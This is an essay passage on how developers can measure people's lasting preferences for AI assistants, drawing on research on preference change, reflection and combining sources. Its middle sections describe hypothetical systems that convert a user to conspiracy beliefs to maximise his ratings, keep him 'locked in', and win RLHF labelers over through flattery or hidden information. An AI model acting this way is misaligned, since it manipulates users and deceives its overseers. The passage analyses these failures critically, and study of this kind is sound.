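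Averaging works well when a preference is constant and the answers are noisy. But if Alice had eaten meat for twenty years and become a vegetarian last year, an equally weighted average would still imply that she eats meat most days. Giving recent years more weight would help here, but someone would have to decide how much more. If her latest choice came from a momentary temptation, perhaps it should count for less.

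### Systems that influence what people want

Following someone's latest view becomes riskier when the assistant can change that view. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He dislikes the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. If the system shows him three, his ratings add up to +100, compared with zero if it shows him nothing. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings will therefore convert him, although he didn't want this at the start. If only his final view counts, converting him scores higher than showing him nothing after just one theory.

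Judging everything by Bob's original view prevents this only if he did not begin as a believer. If he did, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories even after he lost interest, and try to win him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because the system may have kept him saying he wants more of the same. His answers would then be very stable, so a developer who chose between systems by how stable their users' preferences were might pick the one that had locked Bob in.

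Following the original view can also leave someone unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him miserable, and he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that acts only on his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all. One of the most cautious lets the system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. This rule protects Bob, but only because the system does nothing. Carroll and colleagues find that each rule either risks unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful.

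These cases are simple and invented, so they show that the rules can fail but not how often they would. We also can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is unwanted. If Bob's story were about a student who dislikes a subject at first but comes to value it, the numbers could be identical, but many people would approve of the influence.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual form of RLHF resembles following the latest view, because labelers judge a response after reading it. A model can then earn a higher rating by flattering the labeler or hiding information. Asking the labeler again a few days later might reveal part of this problem, if the effect of the flattery has worn off. It would not help if she still believed a false claim from the response.

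### Preferences after reflection, and standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider aiming for what people would want if they knew more or had thought harder. This works when someone learns that a food is harmful or notices that two of her goals conflict. It doesn't help much when she takes up a new way of life or her tastes drift, because neither the old nor the new preference is necessarily better informed.

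Developers would also have to estimate what someone would think after reflection. They could ask people to deliberate before answering, but it can be hard to tell the effects of reflection from those of fatigue, as in the kidney-allocation experiments.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that general-purpose assistants should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than maximize the satisfaction of a person's preferences. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the person wants, leave hard choices to them, let their values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people. It would still need to learn each user's preferences, but only to help within these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning preferences directly can be enough for narrow tasks such as shopping for groceries or planning a trip.

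This would help with Alice. A good assistant could remind her of her earlier request, ask whether she has changed her mind or is just hungry, and then respect her answer. It would not need to calculate which version of Alice has the right preferences. The assistant's standards could also stay the same while her tastes changed, so those standards are a more plausible lasting objective than any particular taste.

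Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much human feedback already works this way. When labelers judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, they apply a standard instead of saying what they would personally like. But people also have to choose and interpret the standards, so the measurement problem remains. Two people can agree that an assistant should respect autonomy and still disagree about whether it should order Alice's meal.

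The retests by Boerstler, Keswani, Markiewicz and their colleagues all repeated judgments about particular cases, so they can't show the stability of general statements about AI, such as "an assistant should tell me when it thinks I am wrong". People may answer more consistently about general statements, as they do when rating their own attitude to risk in general, but they might also agree with almost any principle that sounds reasonable. Before relying on such statements, a developer should ask the same people again some months later, in different words, and check whether they apply the principles consistently to specific cases.

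### Combining the sources

The sources tend to go wrong for different reasons. Self-reports can reflect a flattering self-image, paid tasks can be confusing or too short, and everyday behaviour can reflect habit or a lack of alternatives. If all three sources agree, any one of these problems is unlikely to explain the result. Agreement between sources is therefore better evidence of a lasting objective than getting the same result repeatedly from one source.

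Simply averaging the sources would be a mistake, however, because they often measure different things. A smoker's wish to stop and her twenty cigarettes a day do not average out to a wish for ten. It makes more sense to give each source a separate job:

- **Direction.** What people say after some thought can show what they are trying to achieve, such as a secure retirement or a calmer news feed.
- **Strength.** Choices with real costs can show how much money or time they would give up for it.
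- **A check.** Everyday behaviour can show whether the plan works in practice and when to ask again.

The pension fund could start by asking its new member what she wants from her retirement. But Bokern and colleagues point out that self-reports don't provide quantities. A rating of 4 out of 10 doesn't measure how much income she would give up for more certainty. To find that out, the fund needs to have her choose between specific pensions, preferably in more than one format, since the three methods in Goossens and colleagues' survey of pension fund members implied very different levels of caution. If her choices implied a wide range of caution, the fund could pick an investment acceptable across most of that range. If she later moved her savings into cash after a fall in the market, the fund would have a reason to talk to her, but not to assume that her goals had changed.

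Social media companies already combine sources to some extent. According to *Bonsai* (2025), some platforms ask users whether particular posts were worth their time, then use models to predict the answers for other posts. Platforms have far more clicks than survey answers, so it is reasonable to use clicks to estimate what people would say. But companies also have a commercial reason to give engagement more weight. When Meta tested feeds closer to chronological order in 2020, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

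Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets first by what users wanted, then using a standard of their own to break ties. Participants could answer only yes, indifferent or no for each tweet, so many tweets had equal scores. The original simulation broke these ties at random. When the researchers instead used hostility towards the other political side to break them, the feed contained much less hostility and did not increase people's exposure to their own side.

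Developers who combine sources still have to decide which one takes priority when they conflict. If they decide after seeing the data, they could pick whichever source supports the product they already want to build. It would be better to set the rule in advance and, where possible, let the user set it. When Alice first asks her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, it could ask what she wants it to do if she later changes her mind. She might choose a day's delay before it follows the new instruction, so that a passing craving would not override her original request but she would not be bound by it for years.
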